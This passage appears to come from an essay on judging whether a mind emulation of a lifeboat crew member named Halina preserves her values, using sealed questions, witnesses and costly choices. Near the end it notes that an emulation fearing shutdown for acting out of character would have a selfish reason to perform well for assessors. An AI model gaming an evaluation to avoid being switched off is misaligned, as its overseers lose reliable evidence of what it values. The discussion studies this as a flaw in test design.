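Held-back questions are also much better at testing memory than values. Assessors can check the emulation's answer about who trained Halina, but if nobody ever asked her whether she would report a crewmate for drinking, they have nothing to compare its answer with. A custodian could ask her a few such questions before the scan and seal the answers, but the emulation might remember giving them. The best compromise may be to ask why she did things she never discussed. If the station log shows that she once refused to launch, assessors could compare the emulation's explanation with what the rest of the crew understood at the time.

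### People who knew her

Witnesses can supply the facts for these questions and describe Halina as others see her. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that personality psychologists already separate self-reports from reports by others. Guo's friends outperformed strangers, which is a reason to use judges who knew the person.

But friends who merely chat with the emulation are likely to notice its turns of phrase, as Wellyanto's participants did, and judge whether it sounds like her. Assessors would learn more by asking a friend what Halina once did for a crewmate and what she lost by doing it. They should record each witness's answers separately, before the scan, and seal them too.

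Witnesses misremember, and they tend to assume the people close to them share their values. Halina's husband may badly want the upload to have worked, while a relative who dislikes the idea may find fault with anything the emulation says. If a witness and the emulation disagree about the night of the wedding, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, both may be repeating a version the family settled on years ago. And if the emulation takes forty years to build, most of the witnesses will be dead, leaving only their recorded statements.

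### Choices that cost something

Imitations are best at talk, so assessors should also look at what the emulation gives up. Suppose its operators allow it a fixed number of running hours each month, and it likes to spend them talking with Halina's husband. The lifeboat station needs someone to go through its engine logs, which Halina could do well. If the emulation gave up some of its time with him to do this, month after month, without anyone suggesting it, that would be better evidence of her loyalty than any retelling.

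Giving something up is a sacrifice only if the one who gives it up minds losing it. A system trained on the transcripts might have learned that Halina makes sacrifices for the crew, and it could give them all its time without minding the loss. Assessors would need separate evidence that its evenings mattered to it, such as how it behaved when a technical fault took them away.

Operators could also spoil the test. If the emulation believed they would switch it off for acting out of character, it would have a selfish reason to help the station. If they always restored its lost hours afterwards, it would soon learn that it gave up nothing by being generous. They would also be imposing real losses on an emulation that might be a person, in order to find out whether it was the same person who gave the interviews.

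One refusal would not prove much either. Halina turned down a better job for the sake of the crew, but she presumably also missed some training nights because she was tired. Assessors would have to watch the emulation make many ordinary choices over months, and during that time experiences that Halina never had might change what it cared about.
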